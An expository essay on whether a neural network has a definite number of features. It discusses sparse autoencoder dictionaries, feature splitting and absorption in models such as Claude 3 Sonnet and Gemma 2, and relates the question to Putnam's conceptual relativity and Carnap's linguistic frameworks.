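# Counting a neural network's features: conceptual relativity and quantifier variance

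## What is being counted, and the argument that there is no right number

An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them how it answers a question about tennis. Interpretability research tries to explain such behaviour by studying what happens inside the network. One of its main methods is to break a network's internal states into parts, called features, that a person can understand one at a time. One feature might represent text in Arabic script and another the Golden Gate Bridge.

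In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues drew up three lists of features for the internal states halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. The lists had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 entries, and the researchers had fixed all three lengths before they began. Whether a network has a true number of features is partly a question for experiments and partly a philosophical question about what makes a count right.

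### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network computes in layers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, defines a layer as a map $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx + b)$. The layer multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a table of weights $W$, adds a second list $b$, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to each number in the result. Each position in the result is a neuron, and the list of all the neurons' values for a given input is the activation vector. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the layer produces a new activation vector at each token. If the layer has 512 neurons, the vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a plane.

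A direction in that space is an arrow of length one. How far an activation vector reaches along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Every neuron has a direction, the one along its axis, but there are infinitely many others, and some of them seem to mean something. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known result about the vectors that represent words, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands at "queen". The paper takes this as one sign that networks represent features as directions, so that an input with two features gives an activation vector that is the sum of two arrows, each stretched by the strength of its feature. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts a weak form of this idea, that many features are directions, but calls the strong form, that essentially all of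 them are, much more speculative. The definition of "feature" is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and adopted one tentatively.

Features can't be counted simply by counting neurons, because most neurons don't stand for a single feature, though a few come close. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in the paper's own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

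Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, do not by themselves show that a network holds more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features stored along the axes of two neurons, then rotates the arrangement by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but there are still only two features, their directions are still at right angles, and no information has been lost.

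### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading along one direction also picks up a little of the directions it overlaps with.

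Shi and colleagues give an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on with strength $t$, reading along its direction gives $t$ and reading along each of the other two gives $-t/2$. Replacing negative readings with zero then recovers the values of all three features exactly from two dimensions. But if all three features are on equally, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when nothing is on. The scheme is useful only when few features are on at once. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

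The researchers in those experiments knew the number of features because they had put them there, but to say how many the network stored, they still needed a standard for when a feature counts as readable. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single dimension, as opposite directions. A decoder that can cut off negative values reads both almost perfectly when the features are rare, while the best purely linear decoder never accounts for more than half the variance of either. If the standard of accuracy is strict enough, then by their measure the dimension holds two usable features for the first kind of decoder and none for the second.

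We have no list of a real language model's features to check a count against. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can represent an exponential number of features, and make them accessible, provided that only a few are active on any one input. This theoretical ceiling is high enough to allow almost any count.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers look for candidate features in a trained network by training a second, two-layer network called a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls each dictionary entry a latent. Many other papers call the entries features, which presupposes that they are the features to be counted. "Latent" keeps "feature" free for whatever in the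 network an entry is supposed to stand for.

Take an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. The first step is the encoder, which gives each latent an activation strength:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent is active on this input if its strength comes out above zero, and for most latents it does not. The second step is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector:

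$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training then adjusts the directions, the encoder weights and the constants so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, here the sum of the activation strengths (L1), which stands in for the number of active latents (L0). The researcher sets $\lambda$, the weight on this penalty. The direction vectors must have length one, or the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every strength and lengthening every vector to match. Templeton and colleagues get the same effect by multiplying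 each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction vector.

A made-up example shows the effect of the penalty. Let the activation vector be $(3, 4)$, and let the dictionary have a latent for "blue" along $(1, 0)$ and one for "square" along $(0, 1)$. The autoencoder can rebuild the vector exactly with blue at strength 3 and square at strength 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. If we add a third latent, "blue square", along $(0.6, 0.8)$, that latent alone at strength 5 also rebuilds the vector exactly, and the penalty drops to $5\lambda$. Since both reconstructions are exact, training will favour the single compound latent for its lower penalty, if the dictionary has room for it.

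Recovering thousands of strengths from a vector of a few hundred numbers is generally impossible, but it becomes possible when nearly all the strengths are zero. Stronger methods than this one exist. Bricken and colleagues chose this one partly because a stronger method might find structure that the network itself cannot use.

The latents that an autoencoder finds are often interpretable. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model and found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they held latents like this one at a high value, the model generated text that fitted their interpretation. They also ran the method on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Most of the latents they could interpret there responded to a single token,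 so the more complex latents in the original model depend partly on what it had learned.

### Who decides how long the list is

The researcher chooses the dictionary size $m$ before training, and the autoencoder cannot add entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of sizes from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that mark out regions in medical images, tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the length of the activation vector and settled on 16 as the best compromise between accurate reconstruction and readable latents. Templeton and colleagues studied how best to divide a computing budget between more latents and longer training, and found that the best number of latents rose with the budget. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size "subjective".

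The number of latents an autoencoder uses might level off if it had far more than it needed, but the number was still rising in the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained. They called a latent dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Subtracting these leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million, so the corrected count grows much more slowly than the dictionary.

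The number of latents that count as dead depends on how many tokens are sampled. A latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens would look dead in about nine out of ten samples of 10 million tokens. The number also depends on the training technique. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents and so kept more of them in use, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their own share of dead ones.

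It is also unclear whether every latent that fires should be counted. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired extremely rarely, in one dictionary on about one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of these latents and attributed the cluster to the training process. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents belonged to a cluster that fired very rarely. Nearly all the latents in that cluster had the same encoder weights but different decoder directions. They count as one latent if we count rules for when a latent fires and as many if we count directions, so even the number of latents found depends on a convention.

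### The argument

Bricken and colleagues asked in October 2023 whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took an "agnostic position" but leaned towards the first answer, because they had found similar latents in two models trained from different random starting points. They also left the number of features open. On some theories of superposition, they wrote, the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question, while on others there is a true number, and dictionaries of different sizes show the same features at different resolutions.

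The sceptical answer can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Dictionaries of different sizes, trained on the same activation vectors, give different counts.
2. These dictionaries describe the same facts equally well.
3. Nothing else selects one of the dictionaries as the right one.

So there is no fact about how many features the network has.

An example from Leask and colleagues shows the argument's appeal. In it, a network represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes every picture with two active latents. A dictionary of nine, one for each combination, describes every picture with one. If each colour and each shape always has the same strength, both dictionaries reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly, so the fit doesn't settle whether the network has six features or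 nine. Leask and colleagues would say six, because they treat the colours and shapes as fundamental and the combinations as compounds. Those who accept the argument reply that treating them this way needs some other justification.

Premise 1 is the safest, since the researcher sets the number of latents. It isn't trivial, though, because what the latents represent also changes with their number. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a small dictionary with a latent for punctuation in general where a large one has a latent for commas. Premise 2 is less secure. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the activation vectors rebuilt from a 4,096-latent dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, compared with 94.5% for a 131,072-latent dictionary. A defender of premise 2 has to say in what respect the smaller dictionary does equally well.

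Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reject the sceptical view. On their theory a network has one set of atomic features, whose number is unknown and probably very large, and a small dictionary recovers the most common of them. They report that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072. They also prove that, if activation vectors are sparse sums of a rich enough set of features, any smaller dictionary that reconstructs them exactly must use at least twice as many latents on some inputs. That would challenge premise 3, because one dictionary would be more economical than the smaller ones. But the proof assumes that such a set of features exists, which is much of what the sceptic doubts.

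"How the count changes when the dictionary grows" examines premise 1, "Whether dictionaries of different sizes describe the same facts" examines premise 2, and "Whether anything singles out one count" examines premise 3. The step from the premises to the conclusion is itself disputed. Someone could accept all three and conclude only that we can't find out the number, or that "feature" is ambiguous and has a definite count on each of its meanings. To conclude from equally good descriptions that there is no fact about the number, one also needs a view about how counting depends on language. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Eli Hirsch have each proposed one.

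## How the count changes when the dictionary grows

The first premise of the sceptical argument, that dictionaries of different sizes give different counts, goes back to Bricken and colleagues, who followed particular topics from one of their dictionaries to the next. Their clearest case was base64, which encodes any computer file as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 text, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They used the term "feature splitting" for cases where several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one.

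The three base64 latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary split up the cases covered by the single latent in the smaller one. One fires mostly on letters and one on digits. A separate digit latent is useful because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token. A token with one digit in it is therefore never followed by another digit, and the digit latent does much less than the letter latent to make digits likely as the next token. The third latent followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode to plain text, unlike those of the letter and digit latents. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction, so splitting can at least bring out information that is in the activation vectors.

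Bricken and colleagues compared latents that respond to technical writing across dictionaries of different sizes. They linked latents from different dictionaries when their activations were similar enough, with a cut-off they picked partly to keep the diagram readable. Latents from one dictionary both split and merged to form the latents of the next. If they had only split, the dictionaries would have formed a tree, and one could have recovered the short list from the long one by grouping the latents that split from the same one.

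"Towards Monosemanticity" still conjectured that there is an "idealized set of features" that the method would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. On this picture the true features come in clusters. The features in a cluster have similar effects on the network's predictions and therefore similar directions, and a small dictionary covers the whole cluster with one or two less specific latents. Settling the "correct number of features" would then matter less than it first seems, since a small dictionary would still summarize the long list. The paper also raised the possibility that some features are continuous, like positions along a curve, which has no unique division into a finite number of directions. This would undermine the conjecture, and the paper suggested it might be why the splitting continued.

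### Larger models

Measurements on larger models, several of them collected by Shi and colleagues, don't show a size at which the list is complete. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and even the smallest, with one million latents, accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of dictionaries of many sizes, in which one part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows and the other part is constant. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the fitted curve implies that doubling the dictionary cuts the shrinking part by about a sixth, compared with about 3% for random noise with the same number of dimensions, so the larger dictionaries are capturing structure that noise does not have.

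Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve for a layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. In their formula, the unexplained share of the variance is about 31% for 16,384 latents and 25% for 131,072, and it approaches but never reaches 18.6% as the dictionary grows. That limit is an extrapolation, and the curve gives no reason to treat any one dictionary size as the natural place to stop.

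Some of the growth comes from latents for things that smaller dictionaries missed, as Leask and colleagues found by moving latents from one dictionary to another. But other studies have also found splitting. In *Med-SegLens*, the study of medical images, larger dictionaries had more splitting and a much higher share of dead latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lowercase l. They counted a split whenever adding one more latent to a simple detector for the letter raised its accuracy score by more than 0.03. By that standard, splitting was also more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents per input. So the number of latents for "starts with L" depends on how sparse the researcher makes the autoencoder, even when the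 dictionary size is fixed.

Some researchers now correct for splitting with a rule of thumb. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a chatbot's personas, assumes that one feature is spread over about 2.5 latents, so a latent that carries part of an essential feature need only fire on 40% of the relevant samples. The 2.5 figure comes from measurements on other dictionaries, which averaged between 1.5 and 3 latents per feature. Dividing the size of a dictionary by 2.5 would not give the number of features, because those measurements count the latents needed to detect a concept that somebody has already named, not how many concepts there are.

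### Why a longer list costs less

The coloured shapes example shows why the list grows even when there is nothing new to find. Suppose the three colours and three shapes are six perpendicular unit vectors, and every input is the sum of one colour and one shape, each at strength 1. The dictionary of six latents then has two active at strength 1 on every input, so L0 and L1 are both 2.

In the dictionary of nine, the "red triangle" latent points halfway between red and triangle. The distance from zero to the input is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, so this latent alone, at strength 1.41, rebuilds the input exactly. L0 is 1 and L1 is 1.41. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the sparsity penalty is about 30% lower for the one with nine latents, whatever the penalty's weight.

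The dictionary can also have seven or eight entries. The table gives one way of using each size from six to nine, assuming all nine combinations are equally common. All four dictionaries rebuild every input exactly.

| Dictionary size | Latents | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | three colours, three shapes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | the same six, plus "red triangle" | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 8 | blue, green, three shapes, and red combined with each shape | 1.67 | 1.80 |
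| 9 | all nine combinations | 1.00 | 1.41 |

With eight latents, the dictionary no longer has one for red, although the inputs are unchanged. Splitting in real dictionaries can have the same effect. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation latent can split, leaving no latent for punctuation in general, which may be the category the network uses.

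The list can grow beyond nine latents. Suppose each colour and each shape can come at strength 1 or strength 2. A strong red with a weak triangle then points in a different direction from a weak red with a strong triangle, and equal strengths give a third direction. One latent for each direction makes 27 latents, although there are still only three colours and three shapes. For a strong red with a weak triangle, L1 is then 2.24, compared with 3 for separate colour and shape latents.

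Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, used this kind of reasoning to explain the splits that Bricken and colleagues had seen. He also pointed out that a latent for a combination of features can take the place of a latent for a single feature. Suppose a network has two common features and a rare one, and the dictionary has three latents, enough for each feature to have its own. If the penalty is strong enough, the dictionary can end up with one latent for each common feature, one for the two together, and none for the rare feature.

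Makelov and colleagues built a case in which everyone can agree on the right number of features. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the data were two round clouds of points in a space of 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7, so a researcher choosing between them by loss would pick 1,000 latents for two clusters. Makelov and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small's representation of an attribute with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small and mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident meaning.

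### The unlimited dictionary

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture is about a dictionary with no size limit, a case that can be worked out mathematically. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, begins with an activation vector on which two latents are active. Their two arrows, placed end to end starting from the constant vector that the decoder always adds, form a path to the reconstructed vector, and the L1 penalty is the length of that path. A single latent that points straight from the constant vector to the reconstructed vector gives a shorter path, so replacing the two latents with it lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A dictionary with no size limit always has room to add that latent.

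The optimal dictionary therefore needs only one active latent per input, with a separate latent for each direction in which the data lie. Activation vectors on the same ray, a straight line running outwards from the constant vector, can share a latent. Dorrell tested this by training a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm.

So an unlimited dictionary would return something, as the conjecture says, but it would be a list of the directions in the researcher's sample of activation vectors. That list gets longer as the researcher collects more text. It also depends on the weight on the penalty, which in Dorrell's analysis sets an error threshold. Once the error on every activation vector is below that threshold, adding another latent is no longer worthwhile. These results describe an ideal solution to the training problem,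 and real autoencoders stop far short of it because they have a simple encoder and imperfect training. The results still undercut the idea that ever larger dictionaries would bring us to the network's own list of features.

Some splits may not be artefacts. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics. On Till's account, the network has one feature for "the" and others for the subject of the text, and the autoencoder has combined them. Bricken and colleagues accepted that the sparsity penalty might have this effect, but suspected that the network does have some of the combined features. If the network had only a "the" feature and a physics feature, it would predict the next word by adding a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics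 could make a sharper prediction.

This is a reason a network would benefit from such features, but it doesn't show that this network has them. Bricken and colleagues did observe that the split latents predict different words. Their latent for "the" in mathematical writing makes "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, and a more specific one for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. But a latent that combined "the" with "machine learning" would also predict different words, because the effects of features on the predictions of their one-layer model approximately add up. We would need to know whether the latent's predictions are sharper than the sum of those two features' effects would produce.

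As another test, Till proposed penalizing latents whose directions are close together and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. A reader of his post tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of latents active. This was one quick run, but if the result held up, it would suggest that much of the crowding is avoidable.

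### Absorption

In the table's seven-latent dictionary, the "red" latent has to stay off for red triangles, because the "red triangle" latent already supplies all the red that the reconstruction needs. Anyone who looked at the inputs on which the "red" latent fires would see red squares and red circles and conclude that it detects red. Chanin and colleagues use the term "feature absorption" for cases where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent already supplies its contribution.

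Bricken and colleagues had found something similar. Their Arabic latent did not activate on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another latent for Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a small experiment with known features. They built activation vectors from four orthogonal features and trained a dictionary of four latents on them. One feature was on 25% of the time and the other three were each on 5% of the time. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four. Then they changed one of the rarer features so that it was on only when the common one was. The common feature's latent no longer fired when the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features.

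The arithmetic is similar to that for the coloured shapes. The two features occur together on 5% of inputs, and the common one occurs alone on 20%. With one latent for each feature, these inputs contribute $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.30$ to the average L1. With absorption they contribute $0.05 \times 1.41 + 0.20 \times 1 \approx 0.27$, and the reconstruction is still exact. Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the common feature varied a little, its latent still fired on some inputs with both features, but at 0.22 instead of about 1.

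Their main experiment looked for the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. They showed the model a couple of example words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple detector fitted to labelled examples, on the activation vectors for 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. The probe shows how well the activation vectors encode the first letter. They then searched published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent closest to each probe. No dictionary's latents did as well as the probes.

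One latent in a 16,000-latent dictionary seemed to detect words starting with S, scoring 0.81 where 1 means no misses or false alarms. But it did not fire on "short", a word the model can spell and a probe for S classified correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe's as the main S latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about the same amount of "starts with S". Shi and colleagues report that switching it off cut the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 points on the raw scale the model uses to rank its answers, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

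Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. To estimate its rate, they took the words that the probe classified correctly and counted those on which all of a letter's latents were silent and a single other latent carried the letter information instead. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and reached an average of about 0.35. This measure is rough. Shi and colleagues note that it depends on three thresholds set by hand and that nobody has estimated its false positive rate. It also misses cases in which several latents carry the information together, so Chanin and colleagues think it is an underestimate. It covers only first letters, in roughly the first two thirds of the model's layers.

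Absorption makes a count of latents misleading even when the total is right. The dictionary in the small experiment had four latents for four features, but one stood for two features together and another stood for a feature with exceptions. In Gemma 2 2B, a researcher describing each latent would list "starts with S" once and "short" once, as if there had been no absorption. To find every latent that carries "starts with S", the researcher would also have to include the "short" latent and any other word latents that have absorbed some of it. Larger dictionaries tend to have more of these.

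Absorption also affects the evidence about what the network contains. Dorrell proves that in the ideal dictionary, if one latent fires only when another does, the two must point in the same direction. He then checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 small and found none that broke the condition he derived. The network could still have general features with more specific ones beneath them, such as "dog" and "labrador", because the training objective would remove such pairs from the dictionary.

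Small dictionaries are no more trustworthy than large ones. An autoencoder with fewer latents than features can lower its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together into one latent. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging in a later paper, and it gets stronger as the dictionary gets smaller. Shi and colleagues add that a merged latent is a mistake only if the network represents the two features separately. Networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves, and a dictionary that merges the same ones describes the network correctly.

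## Conceptual relativity: Putnam's argument that a count can depend on the language chosen

A dictionary of six latents and a dictionary of nine can both rebuild the coloured shapes perfectly, so six and nine may seem to be two ways of counting the same thing. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that some counts do differ only in this way, and he called the phenomenon conceptual relativity. His standard example is a world so small that there seems to be nothing to disagree about.

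### Three objects or seven

Putnam (1990), in *Realism with a Human Face*, sets out the example in an essay called "Truth and Convention". Imagine a world that contains three individuals, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and nothing else. The logician Rudolf Carnap, with whom Putnam had worked on miniature worlds of this kind in the early 1950s, would count three objects in it. Some Polish logicians would not. In their theory of parts and wholes, mereology, any two objects make up a further object, their mereological sum, which has both of them as parts however far apart they are. Putnam's "Polish logician" therefore looks at the same world and counts seven objects:

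$$a,\quad b,\quad c,\quad a+b,\quad a+c,\quad b+c,\quad a+b+c$$

Marvan (2016) notes in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* that the Polish logician counts $2^n - 1$ objects when there are $n$ individuals. Each individual is either in a sum or out of it, which gives $2^n$ combinations, one of which is empty. Some logicians also accept the empty combination as a "null object" that is part of everything, so they would count eight objects when there are three individuals.

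Putnam holds that "how many objects are there?" has no answer until we settle how we are using the words "object" and "exist". Once we have settled that, we have to count, and we can get it wrong. Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, quotes Putnam's remark in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987) that someone who chooses Carnap's language must say three "because that is how many there are". A follower of Carnap who said four would have miscounted.

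Putnam rejects the natural objection that there is one world, like a piece of dough, which people can cut up in different ways. He asks what the parts of the dough are. If the answer is the seven objects on the list, we have only repeated the Polish logician's description and still lack a neutral one that both sides could start from.

### Translating between the two

Suppose $a$ is red, and $b$ and $c$ are black. The Polish logician will say that there is an object that is partly red and partly black, namely $a+b$. Carnap will say that there is no such object. There are rules for translating each speaker's sentences into sentences the other accepts, even though the two seem to contradict each other.

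The Polish logician can easily translate Carnap's statements by replacing "object" with "object with no parts except itself", which applies only to $a$, $b$ and $c$.

The other direction is harder, because nothing in Carnap's world corresponds to $a+b$. Putnam translates whole sentences and leaves phrases like "the object that is partly red and partly black" without a translation of their own. One way to do this for a world of three individuals is to replace each mention of a sum with a mention of three individuals. "There is an object" becomes "there are individuals $x$, $y$ and $z$, not necessarily different". "It is partly red" becomes "at least one of $x$, $y$ and $z$ is red". Two sums are the same if they come from the same individuals.

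"There is an object that is partly red and partly black" then becomes "there are $x$, $y$ and $z$, at least one of them red and at least one black". This is equivalent to "there is a red object and there is a black object", which Carnap accepts. Translating "there are exactly seven objects" takes 24 variables, three for each of the seven sums and three more to rule out an eighth. The result is a long sentence of Carnap's language that is true if and only if there are exactly three individuals.

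| Speaker | Sentence | In the other speaker's language |
|---|---|---|
| Polish logician | There are exactly seven objects. | There are exactly three objects. |
| Polish logician | Some object is partly red and partly black. | There is a red object and there is a black object. |
| Polish logician | $b+c$ is wholly black. | $b$ is black and $c$ is black. |
| Carnap | There are exactly three objects. | Exactly three objects have no parts except themselves. |
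| Carnap | No object is partly red and partly black. | No object without smaller parts is partly red and partly black. |

The number words cannot be translated on their own either. The Polish logician's "seven" does not mean "three". In a world of five individuals, Carnap would count five objects and the Polish logician 31, and the Polish logician would not count five in any world.

### Professor Antipode

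Putnam's argument combines several claims that one can accept or reject separately. He holds that the two descriptions are equivalent but look incompatible, and that neither is better than the other. He concludes that there is no fact, independent of the choice of description, about how many objects there are. The translation supports the claim of equivalence, and "three" and "seven" clearly look incompatible. The dispute is mostly about whether one description is better than the other.

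Putnam invents an opponent, Professor Antipode, who thinks that an object consisting of the Eiffel Tower and his own nose is "just plain crazy". Antipode can accept the translation and use it to support his own view, much as the philosopher W. V. Quine had argued about numbers. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell showed how to replace every sentence about numbers with one about sets, and Quine took this as a reason not to believe in numbers over and above sets. Likewise, Antipode argues that if "there is a red object and there is a black object" can replace the Polish logician's sentence, then talk of sums is a useful make-believe and there are really three objects.

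Putnam points out that Quine's argument doesn't settle which set of things to accept when a reduction works in both directions, because we could then do without either. That doesn't help him much here, because although the sentences translate both ways, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are on both lists. We can drop the sums by using Carnap's language, but we can't drop the individuals by using the Polish logician's. Antipode therefore has a real argument for three, since the shorter list lets us express everything the longer one does.

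Putnam sides with Carnap, who would have said that we may find one language convenient on some days and the other on other days. He also denies that we can settle the matter by asking whether the two colour sentences are equivalent. He lists seven positions on how they are related, among them that they are logically equivalent, that they agree in truth but differ in meaning, and that one is false and the other true. He thinks none of these is the correct one, because notions like "same meaning" are not well enough defined to decide such a case. This is awkward for him because Antipode's position is on the list, so he can't call it false and can only say that the rest of us don't have to share it.

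### Carnap's frameworks

The idea that we first choose a way of speaking and then count goes back to Carnap. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he starts from the question of whether numbers and properties exist. To talk about a new kind of thing, he says, we have to introduce new expressions with rules for using them, and he calls the result a linguistic framework. Some questions arise inside a framework, such as "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?", which we answer by looking, and "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?", which we answer by calculating.

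Philosophers who ask whether there are really numbers are asking about the whole system from outside, so it doesn't help to tell them that five is a number and that therefore there are numbers. Carnap thinks that nobody has given this external question a clear content. He suggests that it comes down to the practical question of whether to adopt the framework. We can have good and bad reasons for adopting one, such as how efficient and simple it is, but these are matters of degree. Everyday talk of things works well, which is a reason to go on talking that way but not evidence that the world of things is real.

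One of his examples is the choice of coordinates in physics. Physicists could state all positions as fractions without contradicting any measurement, because every measurement yields a fraction. But they would lose ordinary geometry, where a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of $\sqrt{2}$, which is not a fraction. They use the real numbers instead, mainly for mathematical simplicity.

Carnap's distinction covers many more cases than Putnam's thesis. The two systems of coordinates are not equally good, and Carnap does not require that everything said in one framework be translatable into another. Putnam's thesis covers only cases where such a translation is possible, and in those cases he accepts that both descriptions are true.

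### Different interests or the same ones

Conceptual relativity is easy to confuse with conceptual pluralism, a weaker and much less controversial idea. A physicist can describe a room as a swarm of particles, and its owner can describe it as two chairs and a table. Putnam's conceptual pluralism holds that both descriptions are true and that the physicist's is not superior. According to Marvan, these descriptions don't contradict each other, but nobody can translate talk of furniture into particle physics sentence by sentence, whereas in cases of conceptual relativity the sentences can be translated and do seem to contradict each other.

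Mueller (2003), in *Some Remarks on the Relations of Semantic Externalism and Conceptual Pluralism*, gives a way to tell the two apart, though he uses "conceptual pluralism" for what Marvan calls conceptual relativity. If two descriptions differ because the speakers have different interests, stating those interests removes the puzzle. In conceptual relativity, the difference remains when the interests are the same. Mueller imagines two people whose job is to count the things on a table. Both first count from 1 to 100 to show that they can count. They then go into the room and look carefully, and one reports three things and the other seven.

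The distinction matters because it is easy to show that descriptions serve different purposes. A coarse map and a detailed map of the same county are both useful, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about how many villages the county has.

Putnam's claims for conceptual relativity also became more modest over the years. In the early 1980s he wrote that we "cut up the world" into objects when we adopt a scheme of description, which suggests that there would be no objects without us. This was part of the view he called internal realism, which also held that a true statement is one we could justify under good enough conditions. Massimo Dell'Utri, writing in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, dates internal realism from a lecture in December 1976 to a conference in November 1990, where Putnam gave it up. Putnam had accepted the idea of equivalent descriptions earlier in the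 1970s, when he still believed that truth is correspondence with a world independent of our minds, and he kept it after 1990.

Putnam later kept only a narrower claim. In the preface to *Realism with a Human Face*, he had found an element of convention in every true statement we make, but in *Ethics without ontology*, Putnam (2004) claims only that what exists may depend on our conventions "in certain cases". Later still, he explained that calling the existence of sums conventional means that we can state all the facts with or without them. He also came to insist that there would be thousands of species of ants even if nobody had ever had the word "ant". Marvan concludes that on the final version we choose only how to describe what exists, not what exists, and that the examples come from a few special areas of language. If that is right, we have no general argument that counting depends on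 language, and anyone who claims that a particular count is relative in this way has to show it for that count.

### Whether a convention can settle what exists

In "The Number of Things" (2002), Peter van Inwagen argued that Putnam's argument is ultimately unintelligible. According to Marvan, one of his objections is that conventions can't bring anything into existence. Van Inwagen thinks there is no such thing as the sum of a cat and a dog, and that postulating one is no better than postulating the Golden Mountain.

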